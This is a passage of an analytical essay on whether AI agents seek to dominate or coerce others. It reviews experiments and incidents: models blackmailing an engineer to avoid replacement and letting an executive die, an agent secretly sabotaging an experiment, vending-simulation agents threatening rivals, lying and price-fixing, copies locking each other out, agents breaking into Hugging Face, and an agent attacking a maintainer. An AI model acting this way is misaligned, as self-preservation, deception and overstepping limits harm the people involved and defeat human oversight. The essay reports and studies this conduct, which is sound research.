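The best-known experiment of this kind involves a human victim. Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* quotes Anthropic's description of the original version, in which Claude Opus 4 read a company's emails. The emails implied that a new AI would soon replace Claude and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Claude often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

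This is an attempt at subordination, in the sense used for Rosa, the technician at the chemical plant. Controlling the engineer helps the model if the decision is his and the model would otherwise lose its chance to pursue its goal. Embarrassing him would not in itself help the model.

Anthropic then tested 16 models from several companies. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), blackmail rates reached 96 percent, and models often disobeyed direct orders not to do harm. They blackmailed people more often when they treated the situation as real in their written reasoning, which counts against the idea that they were only playing along with an obvious test.

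Some models went beyond blackmail. Fortune (2025) described a version in which the executive's life depended on an emergency alert that the model could cancel. Most models were willing to let him die if he threatened to replace them and his plans conflicted with their assigned goal. Removing the executive this way would serve an amoral agent better than blackmail if his death ended the threat for good. Anthropic itself called the setup "extremely contrived".

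The researchers also closed off milder options, for instance by telling the models they couldn't reach the other decision-makers. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* summarizes a follow-up by Gomez that gave ten models an independent channel for raising concerns. Blackmail fell from 38.73 percent of runs to 1.21 percent. This result fits an agent with or without moral motives. An amoral agent might switch to the channel, but only if complaining gave it a good enough chance of getting its way, while a model with some scruples would switch more readily.

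### Acting out a story about AI

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains Claude 4's behavior partly by its safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools and couldn't act on its own. When it was put in a dramatic situation with tools and secrets, it seems to have taken the prompt as the start of a story and done what AIs in stories do. On this explanation, its behavior had little to do with calculating advantages.

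They found support for this in a related test, in which Claude Sonnet 4 had an opportunity to sabotage research. It misbehaved more when the prompt gave it a name other than Claude. Changing the name doesn't change what an agent could gain by sabotage, so an amoral agent would have had no reason to act differently. But a model that had learned good behavior as part of a character called Claude might well lose some of that behavior when given another name.

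Training results support the same conclusion. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, along with fictional stories in which AIs behave well. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, though the stories weren't about blackmail. In another experiment, training on examples of an AI turning down similar temptations reduced misbehavior only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

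The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onward no longer blackmail anyone in this test. The result is less reassuring for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, the earliest of these models, because Anthropic trained them on scenarios much like the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed people, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

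Other companies' models vary widely. In *TrustMI* (2026), the open model Qwen 3.5 27B used blackmail in 76 percent of runs, while five other open models, including a smaller Qwen and a much larger Llama, never did. The researchers could move the 27B model's rate anywhere between 8 and 92 percent by adjusting, inside the model, how much it trusted its user. All six models faced the same incentives, so the difference must come from the models themselves. The five that never used blackmail may have had scruples, failed to notice the opportunity, or had a different idea of how the story should go.

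A refusal may also mean only that the model has seen the scenario before. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail test and a corporate-espionage test 48 times in total, and the models refused. It concludes that a real test would need harder, less widely known scenarios.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for new cases of misalignment. In one scenario, an AI company plans to remove a model's representations of its own inner states. The agent running the experiment has already objected that the model could no longer withdraw its consent. In that role, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret. Several other models also interfered, but nearly always told the team.

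Here an AI overrode people, apparently out of concern for another AI, so an agent that takes decisions out of human hands isn't necessarily amoral. Lynch and colleagues say they deliberately searched for failures and adapted the scenarios to particular models, so the rates are a poor guide to which model is worst. Gemini also wrote in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test.

### Threatening the competition

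An agent whose goal is to make money can almost always make more, and this gives it a clear reason to care what its rivals do. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which an agent runs a vending-machine business for a year in simulation. The agent negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and deals with complaints, and its score is the money it has at the end.

In Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version of Vending-Bench, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other. A profile of the company that built the test, *Andon Labs*, quotes a prompt telling the agents that only the most profitable will keep operating and the others will be shut down. This gives each agent both of the reasons Hobbes described for weakening its rivals, gain and safety.

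In one experiment, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became a competitor's wholesale supplier and waited until the competitor depended on it, much as a hospital depends on its only electricity company. It then threatened to cut off supplies unless the competitor charged the prices the model wanted. Of all the experiments with language models, this comes closest to an agent putting itself in a position to dominate another and then using that position. But the behavior was unusual even for that model, and the competitor could presumably have looked for another supplier.

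According to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, Claude Opus 5 later similarly tried to control rivals by acting as their wholesaler, and it put threats in business emails. It also broke 11 agreements, many more than the other models did. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that it invented rival bids to pressure suppliers and ignored customers who were owed refunds.

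Misconduct didn't guarantee success. Opus 5 set a record when it ran the business without AI competitors, with an average final balance of $11,182. But TechFeed reports that in the July 2026 arena it came second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400. Sol was also dishonest, since it talked its rivals into a minimum price and immediately undercut them. Distill Intelligence reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in most of its runs and still underperformed. We can't tell from so few results how well these models would have done if they had behaved better.

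Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 earned less than earlier Claude models and, apart from some price-fixing, showed none of their deception or power-seeking. Anthropic had traced misbehavior to a part of the training that covered both business skills and resistance to hostile agents, and left that part out for Opus 4.8. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, reports that the lying and the threats to rivals disappeared with it. The model may have earned less because it was more honest or because it knew less about running a business, so its results don't show that good behavior loses money.

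The difference in behavior seems to come from training, since Opus 4.8 faced the same competition as the others. Rewarding an agent for beating ruthless opponents may teach it to be ruthless. Byrnes expects roughly the same result from reward-driven training in general.

These agents probably weren't amoral, however. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) observes that models find excuses for bad behavior, apparently because they don't want to think of themselves as bad. An agent with no conscience would need an excuse only if someone else was going to read it. The agents in these tests also knew they were in a simulation, where no real customer would be denied a refund, and they had been trained on plenty of text about price wars and hard bargaining.

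AI agents that could gain by competing with each other have sometimes colluded instead. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three to eight agents sold the same product, each instructed to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. A cartel like this doesn't require any agent to dominate a competitor, but it harms customers, who weren't part of the agreement and couldn't punish it.

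### Conflicting orders

In another Anthropic experiment, based on behavior the company had seen in real use, three copies of the same model had four hours to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. Only one could succeed, so they were rivals. This is the exception to the loyalty that Dai expects of copies, because each copy had its own goal.

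All the models Anthropic tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage them. They shut down each other's programs, locked each other out of the shared machine and disguised their own work. The conflict began over which language to use, but distrust caused much of the escalation.

Over 120 runs per model, most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended when one agent locked out the rest or never ended. With the newer Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce. The agents worked out that their rivals were following different orders, cleaned up the damage, apologized and often asked for a human to decide.

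Some of the stronger models took control first and made peace afterwards. An amoral agent that had locked out its rivals would have no obvious reason to let them back in, unless it expected a human to find out and object. Mythos Preview considered a lockout and worried that it might harm "real colleagues", and Opus 4.8 wrote that it had "behaved badly". These remarks may not reveal the models' true motives, but they fit the decision to give up an advantage better than pure self-interest does.

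The agents still showed self-interest. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to settle the matter with a speed contest between the languages. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, privately noted that it would probably win and that it shouldn't appear to be choosing the measure to suit itself. The losers kept the agreement and handed over the program. No agent in these runs tried to make a rival work for it. Once an agent had enough control to finish its own task, it had nothing more to gain from the others.

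### Incidents outside the laboratory

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anderson says the agents found each other through a channel nobody had meant them to use, shared methods, and carried on partly because their "peers" were doing it. They mostly looked for other agents after getting stuck on their own tasks.

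The agents controlled computers they had no right to use, but they showed little sign of wanting control over anyone. They joined in because others invited them or set an example. OpenAI thinks that training them to work under a coordinating agent made them more willing to defer to a group. The models were also less likely than usual to refuse hacking tasks, so their behavior is a poor guide to how models with normal training would behave.

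Anderson expects groups like this to become more ambitious. An agent with a large goal needs more help and is more likely to get stuck without it, so it has more reason to recruit or coerce others. The argument is plausible, but Anderson acknowledges that the incident gives it only mixed support, because the group kept to the small goal of doing well on a test.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which a hacking group divided its operation into harmless-looking tasks and had Claude agents carry them out. The campaign shows how people can use obedient agents against others. But people directed it, so it doesn't show what the agents would have sought on their own.

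Two other cases come closer to coercion. In both, the target was a volunteer maintainer, who decides what goes into a piece of shared software. During tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 pressured a maintainer to accept harmful code. Lynch and colleagues describe the other case, in which a maintainer of the graphics library matplotlib rejected an autonomous agent's contribution and the agent published a personal attack on him to change his mind.

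Each agent's task depended on a maintainer's decision. Under Everitt and colleagues' test, an agent in that situation can have an incentive to influence the person deciding. Neither agent had anything to offer that the maintainer wanted, and neither could do the job without him, so each could only pressure him or give up. But each maintainer could still refuse, which means the agents were trying to get their way with people they didn't dominate.
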